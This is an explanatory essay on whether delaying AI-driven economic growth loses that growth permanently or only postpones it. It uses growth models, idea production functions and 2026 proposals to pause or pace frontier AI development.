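# Does delaying AI-driven economic growth lose it for good or only postpone it?

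## What is the difference between losing growth and getting it later?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces each year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the trend for the world as a whole at 2.07 percent a year. Advanced artificial intelligence might raise that rate several times over, because machines that do the work of people, including researchers, could multiply much faster than people do. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones compared a future of 10 percent growth with one of 2 percent, and some forecasters suggest rates as high as 30 percent.

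Many people who expect such an acceleration also fear an *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Some of them want to slow AI development to make that less likely, which would probably postpone the acceleration too. Whether the delay would lose growth permanently or only make it arrive later depends partly on research, population and physical limits, and partly on which quantity one measures.

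### Levels and rates

Growth compounds because each year's increase is a percentage of output that already includes earlier increases. Small differences in the growth rate therefore become large differences in output over time. According to *Economic Growth*, an introductory text, an income that starts at 100 reaches about 270 after a century of 1 percent annual growth, about 1,922 at 3 percent, and nearly 220,000 at 8 percent.

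Economists distinguish two effects that a policy or shock can have. A *level effect* leaves output a fixed percentage lower or higher while growth continues at the same rate. A *growth effect* changes the rate itself, so the gap in output widens every year. In his 1988 article *On the mechanics of economic development*, Robert Lucas treated this distinction as fundamental to any thinking about policy. His example was an inefficiency that reduces an economy's output by 5 percent, which he considered an enormous amount. If removing it takes ten years, growth is half a percentage point faster for those ten years and then returns to its old rate.

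A level effect and a growth effect look alike at first because both change the growth rate. A level effect changes it temporarily and a growth effect changes it permanently, a distinction the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility draws in *The fiscal mix and output*. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* includes an AI scenario of each kind. In the first, AI adds 7 percent to output over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, after which growth returns to 2.07 percent. In the second, growth climbs steadily for twenty years until it reaches 18 percent.

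The same event can have a level effect in one model and a growth effect in another. In the Tax Policy Center's *Tax Reform Affects The Level Of Economic Output*, a cut in US taxes on investment income makes output permanently higher, but output then grows at the old rate. Robert Solow's standard growth model gives the same result. *Two Perspectives on Growth and Taxes* (1994) compares Solow's model with one that draws on the ideas of Frank Knight, in which taxes help determine the long-run growth rate. Working out what delaying AI would do to output therefore requires a theory of where growth comes from.

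### Three kinds of slowdown

People who argue about slowing AI often mean different things by it, and one of these is a halt followed by a restart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has put forward several options, including a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The economist Li Gan (2026) analyses that proposal and its alternatives in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours a version of it under many assumptions, which is to move quickly to AI with general human-level ability and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

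Another kind of delay is a slower pace throughout, without a stop. The AI Futures Project's list includes minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research. Its example shares are 70 and 25 percent, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. The list also includes a rule that companies use nine-month-old models for their AI research, so that AI would help less with its own development.

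The last kind is a permanent halt, which can happen without anyone intending it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64 percent of Americans said that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work, should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A halt on those terms has no end date. It could last three years, or it could be permanent if developers never meet the condition.

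### One year late

Suppose output grows by 2 percent a year until AI raises growth to 10 percent, at once and for good. Let year 0 be the moment of the jump, and let output then be 1. With continuous compounding, *t* years of growth at rate *g* multiply output by e^(*gt*), so if the jump happens on time, output in year *t* is e^(0.10*t*).

If the jump comes a year late, the economy spends one more year growing at 2 percent and grows at 10 percent from then on. Its output in year *t* is then e^(0.02 + 0.10(*t* − 1)), which simplifies to e^(0.10*t* − 0.08). Dividing this by the on-time output gives e^(−0.08), or 0.923, in every year after the late jump. The late economy is about 8 percent poorer in year 5, year 50 and year 500. This is a level effect, and the percentage shortfall at a given date is the *output gap*.

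The *date lag* is how many years later a delayed economy reaches a given level of output. Here it is 0.8 years, because 0.10*t* − 0.08 reaches any given value 0.8 years after 0.10*t* does. The lag is shorter than the one-year delay because the economy still grew 2 percent while waiting, which would have taken 0.2 years at 10 percent growth. In general, delaying a jump in growth from *g*₀ to *g*₁ by *D* years leaves a gap of 1 − e^(−(*g*₁ − *g*₀)*D*) and a lag of *D*(1 − *g*₀/*g*₁). At these growth rates, a three-year delay leaves output about 21 percent lower and 2.4 years behind.

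A permanent 8 percent loss of output and a delay of under ten months describe the same path, though the loss sounds worse. The loss is a percentage of an output that keeps growing, so the missing amount grows too. The delay is short because a fast-growing economy grows by 8 percent in well under a year. The percentage gap roughly equals the growth rate multiplied by the lag. At 2 percent growth, an 8 percent gap would mean a lag of four years. A one-year lag means a gap of 2 percent in an economy growing at 2 percent, and of about 16 percent in one growing at 18 percent. Faster growth after the jump therefore makes a given lag look worse in percentage terms, although nothing arrives any later.

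In an Econlib article on the greenhouse effect, Thomas Schelling expressed climate damage as a delay in reaching a given income. He argued that even if agricultural productivity fell by a third over half a century, Americans would reach in 2051 the income per person they might otherwise have reached in 2050. He also estimated that worthwhile cuts in emissions would cost about 2 percent of output in perpetuity, which was then more than 100 billion dollars a year for the United States. In an economy growing at 2 percent a year, that cost would also put output about one year behind.

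The lag is the right measure for some purposes. A government that fears a foreign rival cares how many months of its lead a pause uses up. Gan represents this concern with a "development deadline", a cap on how many months late any milestone in AI capability may arrive. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, which suggests a cap of about twelve months.

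Neither figure stays constant if the delay also slows later growth. If the late economy grows at 9.9 percent after its jump, 0.1 percentage points slower than the on-time economy, the difference is negligible at first, but over a century it removes roughly another tenth of output and adds a year to the lag. The table compares this case with a simple halt, a slower pace from the start and a halt that never ends. The lag for a given year is how much later the delayed economy reaches the output that the on-time economy has in that year.

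| Path of the late economy | Output gap in year 10 | Output gap in year 100 | Date lag in year 10 | Date lag in year 100 | Share of the first 50 years' output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump one year late, then 10% growth | 8% | 8% | 0.8 years | 0.8 years | 8% |
| Jump three years late, then 10% growth | 21% | 21% | 2.4 years | 2.4 years | 21% |
| Jump one year late, then 9.9% growth | 9% | 16% | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 11% |
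| Jump on time, but to 8% growth | 18% | 86% | 2.5 years | 25 years | 55% |
| No jump, 2% growth for ever | 55% | over 99.9% | 40 years | 400 years | 94% |

In year 10 the three-year delay and the jump to 8 percent are hard to tell apart. By year 100 the delayed economy is still 2.4 years behind, while the slower one is 25 years behind. It would therefore be hard to tell which had happened from a short record of output after a pause.

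### Adding up the years

The last column of the table is based on a third measure, the loss summed over all years up to some horizon. In its first fifty years, the on-time economy produces 1,474 times its starting annual output, and the economy that jumps a year late produces 1,361 times that amount. The loss is the difference, 113 times starting annual output, which is less than the on-time economy produces in the fiftieth year alone. The late economy passes through the same levels of output but spends an extra 0.8 years near the bottom, so the fifty years end before it reaches the levels the on-time economy passes through in its last 0.8 years.

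The philosopher Toby Ord generalises this reasoning in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He plots how good each year is for humanity as a whole and treats the area under the curve as the value of the future. A delay moves the rest of the curve to the right. The value lost is roughly the value of a year at the end of the curve minus the value of a year now, multiplied by the length of the delay. A year's delay therefore loses no more value in a future of a billion years than in one of a million, unless the final years of the longer future are also better. An existential catastrophe removes all the remaining area, so the loss from it does grow with the length of the future.

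Ord's formula assumes that humanity ends at a fixed date, as it would if the sun burned out. If humanity's own technology causes its end, a delay might push that date back too. The delay would then remove nothing from the end of the curve and would add a little time at today's level.

The choice of horizon matters just as much for short periods. In one policy Gan models, an AI company first does only safety research, then repeats its normal course of development while still putting all spare computing power into safety. Measured over two years, customers lose the entire value of the company's services, but measured over five years, they lose only 13 percent.

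Output is also a poor measure of how good a year is. Economists instead use *utility*, or welfare. Extra consumption adds less utility the richer people already are, so 8 percent of a very large income may matter little. Economists may also give future welfare less weight than present welfare, which is called *discounting*. The *discount rate*, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which that weight falls. At a ρ of 2 percent, welfare 35 years from now counts about half as much as welfare today.

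Ord sets aside most of the usual reasons for discounting. Later people will probably be richer, so a dollar will be worth less to them, but this is a reason to discount money, not welfare. He thinks the chance that humanity will no longer exist should be accounted for explicitly as a risk. He rejects the remaining reason, a bare preference for sooner over later, because he thinks people matter equally whenever they live. Many economists use a positive rate, partly for the practical reason that the sum over an endless future may otherwise be infinite. A positive rate solves this only if the quantity being summed grows more slowly than the weights shrink. In the example, output grows by 10 percent and the discount rate is 5 percent, so the loss is still infinite.

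When the discounted sum of welfare is finite, the loss from a delay is easy to calculate. If *V* is the discounted welfare of the whole path from the jump onwards, delaying that path by *D* years reduces its discounted welfare to e^(−ρ*D*)*V*. With a discount rate ρ of 2 percent, the loss from a one-year delay is about 2 percent of *V*, minus the welfare people enjoy during the year of waiting.

### Four possible outcomes

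If growth stays at 10 percent a year forever, an economy that is 8 percent too small is indistinguishable from one that is 0.8 years late. The two differ once growth changes. If output eventually reaches a maximum set by physical limits, the late economy gets there 0.8 years after it would have without the delay, and the gap closes, but an economy that the delay has permanently damaged might still be 8 percent short.

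Delaying AI-driven growth could cause a permanent level loss, in which output stays a fixed percentage below the path it would have followed. The delayed economy could instead catch up if it grew faster than the on-time one for a while. Growing at 11 percent a year against 10, it would close an 8 percent gap in eight years and lose only the output it missed in the meantime. Whether research can catch up like this depends on the *idea production function*, the formula for how fast knowledge grows given the research effort and existing knowledge.

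The delay could also be a *pure time shift*, after which the economy follows the old path, only later. AI capability shifts this way in Gan's model, where development repeats the same course and reaches every milestone the same number of months late. The transition to fast growth might instead never come, or might lead somewhere else, because the halt became permanent or the world changed before development resumed. In that case the late economy may never reach the levels of the old path, which would leave the date lag undefined.

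## What would a slowdown of AI hold back?

The cost of delaying AI depends on how much growth AI would bring and how much of that growth a slowdown would stop. Estimates of the extra growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

Income per person in the United States has grown steadily since 1870, by about 2 percent a year, and AI might change that trend. In a 2026 article that the blog Conversable Economist summarises, Charles Jones lists electric light, antibiotics, transistors and the internet among the inventions of that period. None of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate.

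### Forecasts and what they assume

The lowest estimates assume that AI does few tasks well. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He judged that most of the tasks AI could then affect were low in value, beyond what it could do reliably, or both. A 2025 projection with the Wharton Budget Model has output 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. Economists at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over a decade in the most exposed countries. AI has become much more capable since Acemoglu wrote,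 so his view of which tasks it can do is probably out of date.

Karger and colleagues also surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2 percent. Under a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts still expected growth of only around 4 percent. Their disagreement about the long run had more to do with how very capable AI would affect the economy than with how soon it would arrive.

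*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, gives a much wider range. It presents three scenarios to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, reports the share of tasks behind each scenario and the resulting size of the US economy.

| Scenario | Share of the economy's tasks done with AI by 2030 | US output compared with no AI, 2030 | Extra output, at an annual rate, January 2030 |
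|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | $0.5 trillion |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | $2.8 trillion |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% higher | $10.9 trillion |

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year. That figure excludes robots, and it includes only a small contribution from AI to research, because research in the model still depends on physical work. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

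How much AI raises output depends as much on the tasks it does not do as on those it does. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of all tasks, measured by spending, free and unlimited, while the supply of everything else stays fixed. If σ is below 1, output rises by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ)). Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. With σ at 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, unlimited free software would add only about 2 percent to output.

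Cognitive work makes up about half of the economy's inputs. Automating all of it would double output if the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 0.5, but would raise output by only 19 percent if σ were 0.2. Economists who agree about what AI will be able to do can therefore still differ fivefold on how much it will raise output. Jones (2026) gives the 19 percent figure and adds that even this gain would take decades to arrive.

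Forecasts of explosive growth assume that few or no human tasks remain to limit output. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who gave roughly even odds of such growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. They also cite a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year once AI can do most work. In some of these models, AI also speeds up research, including research on AI, so growth leads to further growth.

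Many of the lower forecasts describe a level effect, meaning that AI raises output but does not permanently speed up growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but expect the boost to be temporary unless AI also automates the discovery of ideas. A delay loses much less in that case. If AI will eventually raise output by 8 percent and then stop adding to growth, an economy that starts a year late gets the same 8 percent a year later, and from then on its output is what it would have been without the delay. It permanently loses only the gain it missed in the meantime, roughly 8 percent of one year's output. A late jump from 2 to 10 percent growth leaves a lasting gap only if AI raises the growth rate for good.

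### The delays proposed in 2026

The AI Futures Project has proposed the longest delay with a specific date. Its plan, *AI 2040*, would postpone superintelligence to 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to temporarily pause research on the most capable models. "We're not exactly de-growthers," the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor. He argued that people can enjoy the growth only if they avoid the risks.

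Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement did not order or schedule a slowdown.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week later, lists measures that the United States could take alone. They include a pause, minimum shares of computing power, a rule about older models and a legal limit on risk. Under that limit, outside assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's work was, and the government might forbid any company to run more than, say, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group would start pacing in earnest around the time AI fully automates software engineering,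 which its members expect, at the median, between 2027 and 2030.

A slowdown in the United States alone could last only about a year, because the group thinks China would catch up by then. American companies lead Chinese ones by about four to eight months, but China's progress would slow too, because much of it comes from copying American models and methods. A slowdown under an international agreement could last years, potentially decades.

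In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a shorter delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety work. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown pointless because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but he considers current models an excellent subject of study. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside the companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

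ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman quickly committed OpenAI to the evaluators. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had already written that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November and proposed legislation that would include speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without restraint, though he still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

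Voluntary pacing may delay AI by less than its supporters hope. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's attempt to lead by example pushes its rivals towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices.

### What stops and what carries on

Most of these proposals would limit the development of stronger models but let people keep using existing ones. During the AI Futures Project's pause, companies could not train new frontier models, but their engineers would keep making existing ones cheaper to run. Amodei's version would let training continue but give companies time to check and correct each model before moving on to the next.

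Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked how much economic growth and AI capability the world would lose per unit of time if companies stopped training frontier models. He imagined companies making the best existing models available to everyone. Engineers could still adjust the models with a little further training, using say a hundredth of the original computing power each year. They could also improve the software around the models and use data centres more efficiently, and businesses could reorganise their work to use the models better. He wanted answers for one year, five years and longer.

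In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the effect of AI on production depends on five things: how many tasks AI can help with, how widely people use it for them, how much it improves each task, how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them, and how many new tasks appear for people. A halt to training would mainly freeze the number of tasks AI can help with. Adoption would continue, and Karger and colleagues note that even the most powerful technologies can take decades to reshape an economy. A pause would probably reduce output only a little in its first year and more each year after that, as businesses ran out of profitable new uses for the frozen models.

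How quickly they would run out is unknown. In a May 2026 post on his blog Bayesian Investor, the investor Peter McCluskey assumed that about half of AI's near-term economic value depends on new frontier training runs, and tested values from a quarter to 80 percent. Those numbers are his guesses, but the answer to Guthmann's question depends on that share.

### What a pause would do to share prices

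McCluskey wanted to know how a pause would affect his investments and how much political opposition to expect. In his scenario, an international agency restricts large data centres for two years from the start of 2028. The restrictions slow improvement in AI capability to a fifth of its normal speed and cut companies' spending on training by 90 percent. People use existing models more because computing power is cheaper, and robotics carries on almost as before.

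He assumes that without a pause, economic growth climbs to 30 percent a year by 2040. This is mainly meant as what markets might expect in 2028, and he thinks growth could be faster. In his scenario, interest rates in 2029 are about 11 percent without a pause and 7 percent with one.

Under these assumptions, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately falls 27.8 percent and is still down 17.6 percent a year later. Developers of frontier models lose 69 percent of their value. Companies outside the AI sector lose 12 percent at first but recover nearly all of it within the year.

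The length of the pause hardly affects the result. The index falls by 27.5 percent if the pause lasts one year and by 29.6 percent if it lasts four. The fall therefore cannot mainly reflect what the economy loses during the pause. Some of it comes from a brief panic that McCluskey assumes, and some from the regulation he expects afterwards, under which AI improves at half its unrestricted rate.

That regulation also greatly lowers McCluskey's projections of AI revenue. Interpolating between his yearly figures puts the paused AI sector about 1.8 years behind the unpaused one in 2030, roughly the length of the pause. By 2040 it is about 5.5 years behind, and its revenue is 87 percent lower. The two-year pause is therefore not a fixed delay, because he assumes that development never returns to its old speed.

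Market value is also a poor guide to output. A share price depends on the future profits investors expect a company to make, discounted at the going interest rate. It can fall because profits move from AI companies to their customers, with no change in what the economy produces. Investors who sell AI shares also put the money into something else, and over time businesses redirect their spending on equipment and training too. The lasting loss of output would come from slower productivity growth, and McCluskey's post gives no growth path for the economy with a pause to compare with the one without. His valuations are fragile too. In the same run of his model, the AI sector would lose 840 trillion dollars, over eleven times what he assumes the whole index is worth before the pause.

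### Would stopping AI mean stopping technology?

Supporters of a pause often say they favour technology in general and make an exception only for AI. Some critics reply that this position will become harder to hold as AI accounts for more of economic growth. If AI that can replace human labour raises growth tenfold, they argue, it will soon be responsible for most new inventions and improvements in living standards. Pausing it would then be like pausing electricity in 1880, before most other technologies came to depend on it.

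The strength of this argument depends on AI's share of growth. If the economy would grow at 2 percent a year without AI, and a one-year delay removes everything AI would have added that year, then the date lag in years equals AI's share of growth. The table applies this to the forecasts above, assuming that AI would bring each growth rate immediately and permanently.

| Forecast | Growth with AI | AI's share of growth | Output gap after a one-year delay | Date lag |
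|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.07% | 3% | 0.07% | 12 days |
| Median in the survey by Karger and colleagues | 2.5% | 20% | 0.5% | 2.4 months |
| Experts in the same survey, rapid AI progress | 4% | 50% | 2% | 6 months |
| Extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues | 15% | 87% | 12% | 10 months |
| McCluskey, 2040 without a pause | 30% | 93% | 24% | 11 months |

The comparison with a halt to all technology is accurate in the last two rows and a large exaggeration in the first two. Even at 15 or 30 percent growth, it applies only to a halt in the use of AI, because existing models would stay in use if training alone stopped.

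The electricity analogy also shows a weakness in the table. Electrification did not lift American growth above 2 percent, but growth might have fallen without it. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that the economy needed all the great inventions of the past 150 years just to keep growing at its usual pace. If AI is the next such invention, growth without it would be below 2 percent, and AI would matter even under a modest forecast. If growth were 2.5 percent with AI and 1 percent without it, a one-year delay would put the economy about seven months behind.

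Some people who favour slowing AI expect rapid growth regardless. On one such view, the economy would grow by well over 5 percent a year even if AI's basic intelligence stayed at its 2027 level, because engineers could already build robots capable of a good deal of manual work. Sceptics doubt that robots will spread that fast with or without a pause. They add that a limit on AI chips would make robots more expensive to develop, since developers train them partly in computer simulations. The limit would still slow robotics less than language models, because robot developers are shorter of training data than of computing power.

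## Would research catch up after a pause?

Income per person grows in the long run mainly because people find better ways of doing things. A new design or method can raise the output of any number of workers, whereas each extra machine adds less than the one before. An economy that stops research for a year misses a year of discoveries. How much income it loses in the long run depends on how fast its researchers make discoveries when they start again with less knowledge than they would have had.

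### How knowledge grows

Economists write the idea production function as

new knowledge per year = θ × S^λ × A^φ

Here *A* is the stock of knowledge, which economists usually infer from total factor productivity, and *S* is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes when more people do it at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. If it is 0.75, they make only about 1.7 times as much, for example because some duplicate each other's work.

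The exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders new research. Calculus and computers made later research easier, which raises φ. Researchers also tend to make the easiest discoveries first, which lowers φ and can make it negative. A given research effort adds the same amount of knowledge every year if φ is 0, however much people already know, and the same percentage if φ is 1.

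Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of knowledge, *g*:

g = θ × S^λ × A^(φ−1)

### Romer, Jones and the missing year

Paul Romer's 1990 model of growth sets φ to 1, so A^(φ−1) equals 1 for any *A* and growth depends only on research effort. Suppose knowledge grows by 1 percent a year and all research stops for a year. When the same researchers return, growth goes back to 1 percent, but knowledge stays 1 percent below its old path permanently. The economy can close the gap only by doing more research than it would otherwise have done.

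In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a model of semi-endogenous growth, in which φ is below 1. As knowledge accumulates, a given research effort raises it by a smaller percentage, so steady growth requires an ever larger effort. As Jones (2022) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, long-run growth in such models depends on how fast research effort grows. The long-run growth rate is λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of *S*.

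In this model the late economy catches up. Suppose it has a fraction *x* less knowledge than the on-time economy but the same number of researchers. The on-time economy grows at g, while the late one grows at g × (1−x)^(φ−1), which for a small gap is about g + (1−φ) × g × x. The gap therefore shrinks each year by a fraction (1−φ) × g of itself. Tom Davidson derives the same rate in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (2022), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He explains that extra research today takes some of the easier discoveries away from later researchers. A missed year of research leaves those discoveries for later.

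The date lag behaves differently from the percentage gap, and it shrinks as research effort grows. When φ is below 1, A^(1−φ) rises each year by (1−φ) × θ × S^λ, which does not depend on *A*, so it is in effect a running total of all research done. A one-year halt leaves one year's research out of the total, and the delayed economy must do that missing research before it reaches any given level of knowledge. If λ is 1 and the number of researchers has doubled by then, the missing research takes six months.

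If research effort stays constant after a one-year pause, the missed work takes a full year whenever researchers do it, so the lag remains one year permanently. The percentage gap still fades, because it roughly equals the lag multiplied by the growth rate, and growth slows when the same number of researchers face harder problems.

### What one missed year costs

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) supplied the figures that most later work uses. It compares productivity growth with research effort, measured as research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers. Doubling the density of computer chips, for instance, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If λ is 1, the paper's figures for the whole US economy put φ at −2.1, so 1−φ is 3.1. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the same data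 to get a value of 0.32 for the returns to research effort, which is 1 divided by 3.1.

When knowledge grows by 1 percent a year, a one-year halt leaves it 1 percent below where it would have been. This gap shrinks by 3.1 percent a year, so it halves about every 22 years, and about a twentieth of it remains after a century.

Suppose the discount rate is 2 percentage points higher than the growth rate of output. The present value of a permanent loss of 1 percent of output is then 0.01/0.02, or 50 percent of one year's output. If the 1 percent gap instead shrinks by 3.1 percent a year, the present value of the loss is 0.01/(0.02 + 0.031), or about 20 percent of one year's output. The table compares these cases with one in which research effort never grows.

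| Model | Gap after 25 years | Gap after 100 years | Date lag after 25 years | Date lag after 100 years | Present value of the loss, as a share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 1, constant research effort | 1% | 1% | 1 year | 1 year | 50% |
| φ = −2.1, research effort grows 3.1% a year | 0.46% | 0.05% | 5.5 months | 16 days | 20% |
| φ = −2.1, constant research effort | 0.56% | 0.24% | 1 year | 1 year | 26% |

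Slowing research loses less progress than halting it, and the percentage loss can be smaller than the percentage cut in effort. If λ, the exponent on research effort, is 0.75, halving effort for a year reduces that year's discoveries by about 41 percent.

### Estimates that assume no catching up

Some well-known calculations of the value of research give much larger losses. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022), Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers imagine that a country stops all innovation for one year, then carries out the same projects a year late. Income is then lower by one year's growth in every later year. If growth is *g* and the discount rate is *r*, the present value of the loss is *g*/*r* of a year's income. With US growth of 1.8 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent, that is 36 percent. The research would have cost 2.7 percent of a year's income, so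 a dollar spent on research brings about 13 dollars in benefits.

This result holds for any value of φ, however hard new ideas are to find. Jones and Summers assume that the halt delays research effort by a year along with everything else, so the whole path shifts by a year. Charles Jones's model gives a smaller loss only if research effort returns to its original schedule after the halt, so that 2040 has as many researchers as it would have had anyway. This is the more natural assumption for human researchers, because the number of scientists in 2040 depends mostly on how many people grow up and train, which a one-year halt would hardly change. Jones and Summers's assumption fits better where each project needs the results of the one before and extra people cannot speed up the sequence.

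They drop that assumption when they estimate the return on an additional dollar of research, given that later research goes ahead as planned. This return is between 28 and 86 percent of the average return, depending on φ. They also account for the delay before research pays off, which they put at about six and a half years on average, weighting product development, applied research and basic research by US spending on each. This cuts the benefit per dollar from $13 to under $10. The delay also means that a halt in research would have little effect on output in its first few years, so people might wrongly conclude that it did little harm.

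In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Matt Clancy estimated the value of a small acceleration rather than a halt. He supposed that US technological progress runs 5 percent faster for one year, so income per person grows by 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent. Growth then returns to its old rate. The extra 0.1 percent is worth about $90 a year to the average American, or $765 billion across 340 million people over the 25 years the average person has left to work. Life expectancy also rises by an extra 1.8 days, which Clancy values at $479 billion, bringing the total to about $1.2 trillion.

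Clancy also built a fuller model that includes discounting and future generations, and it gives the same total under his default settings. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026) presents this model as a web tool. The model projects the economy over 300 years and measures the gain as the cash that would make people equally well off today.

Clancy's simple calculation assumes that the lead never fades. He compares the economy to a runner who sprints briefly, returns to the old pace and stays ahead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said that science running 10 percent faster for ten years might end up about a year ahead. If the lead instead halved every 22 years, the income part of the calculation would fall from $765 billion to about $530 billion. The difference would be larger over 300 years. The constant lead is probably a deliberate simplification,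 since Clancy's review *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* covers the evidence on this point from Bloom and colleagues.

A full year's halt would remove twenty times as much progress as Clancy's boost adds. On his assumptions, the halt would cost the United States about $24 trillion, nearly four-fifths of a year's output.

Davidson's correction for harder ideas is larger because he counts benefits over a longer period. In a rough calculation, he supposes that a country spends an extra 1 percent of its income on research, which raises income by 0.5 percent. If ideas do not get harder to find, the gain over the next century adds up to 50 percent of a year's income. If ideas do get harder to find and population stops growing, the gain is 22 percent. Over five centuries, the figures are 250 and 38 percent. If research effort grows fast enough to keep productivity growing steadily, the gain is 15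 percent over either period, because the early lead stops mattering sooner when later progress is faster. By the same reasoning, missing some research loses the least income when later research is strongest.

Davidson also attributes only about 40 percent of productivity growth to formal research, and the rest to sources such as better matching of people to jobs and firms' spending on new equipment and software. If he is right, closing every laboratory for a year would open a gap of about 0.4 percent rather than 1 percent.

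### How sure is the estimate of φ?

We can't determine λ and φ separately from the historical record. The number of US researchers has grown by 4.3 percent a year since 1930, while productivity growth has stayed roughly constant or declined. Either extra researchers add little (a low λ) or ideas have become much harder to find (a low φ). Davidson prefers a λ of 0.75 and a φ of −1.4, which makes the gap halve every 29 years instead of every 22. He says he chose λ mostly by intuition and thinks any value from 0.4 to 1 could be right.

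The speed of catching up is less uncertain than either exponent. In steady growth, the gap closes at a rate of (1−φ) × g, which equals λ times the growth rate of research effort. If effort keeps growing by 4.3 percent a year, Davidson's range for λ implies that the gap closes by 1.7 to 4.3 percent a year and halves in 16 to 40 years. The growth of research effort therefore matters at least as much as φ, and a shrinking population could end that growth.

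Other methods give values of φ much closer to 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from 0.02 to 1.44. At the top of that range, a gap would widen over time. Jones and Summers cite Michael Kremer's work on population and very long-run growth, which suggests a φ of 0.1 to 0.4, though they doubt that it applies to modern economies. If knowledge grows by 1 percent a year, those values would make the gap halve in roughly 80 to 115 years, and the loss from a one-year halt would be 34 to 38 percent of a year's output.

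*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) criticises Bloom and colleagues for calculating 1−φ by comparing growth and research effort at two dates, because random variation at either date can distort the answer. The method happens to work well for the cases they studied.

The estimates in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* also vary widely between fields. If λ is 1, the gap closes at the same rate as research productivity falls, so the estimates can also be expressed as half-lives of the gap. The next table uses figures from a 2017 version of the paper, which put 1−φ for the whole economy at 3.4. Where that version gives two versions of an estimate, the table shows both.

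| Field | 1 − φ | Yearly change in research productivity | Half-life of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.4 | −5.3% | 13 years |
| Density of computer chips, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | −6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 7.2 or 4.5 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7 or 11 years |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 6.8 or 3.7 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 11 or 21 years |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | 2.5 or −0.9 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 21 years, or the gap grows |
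| Sales of US companies, over three decades | 1.1 | −11.1% | 6 years |

The half-life for the whole economy is 13 years here rather than 22, mainly because productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year over this period instead of 1 percent. A high φ need not mean slow catching up, as the example of chips shows. Each improvement in chips makes the next only slightly harder to find, but improvements come so fast that research productivity still halves in ten years. A one-year halt in chip research would leave density about 30 percent lower, and half of that gap would close after a decade.

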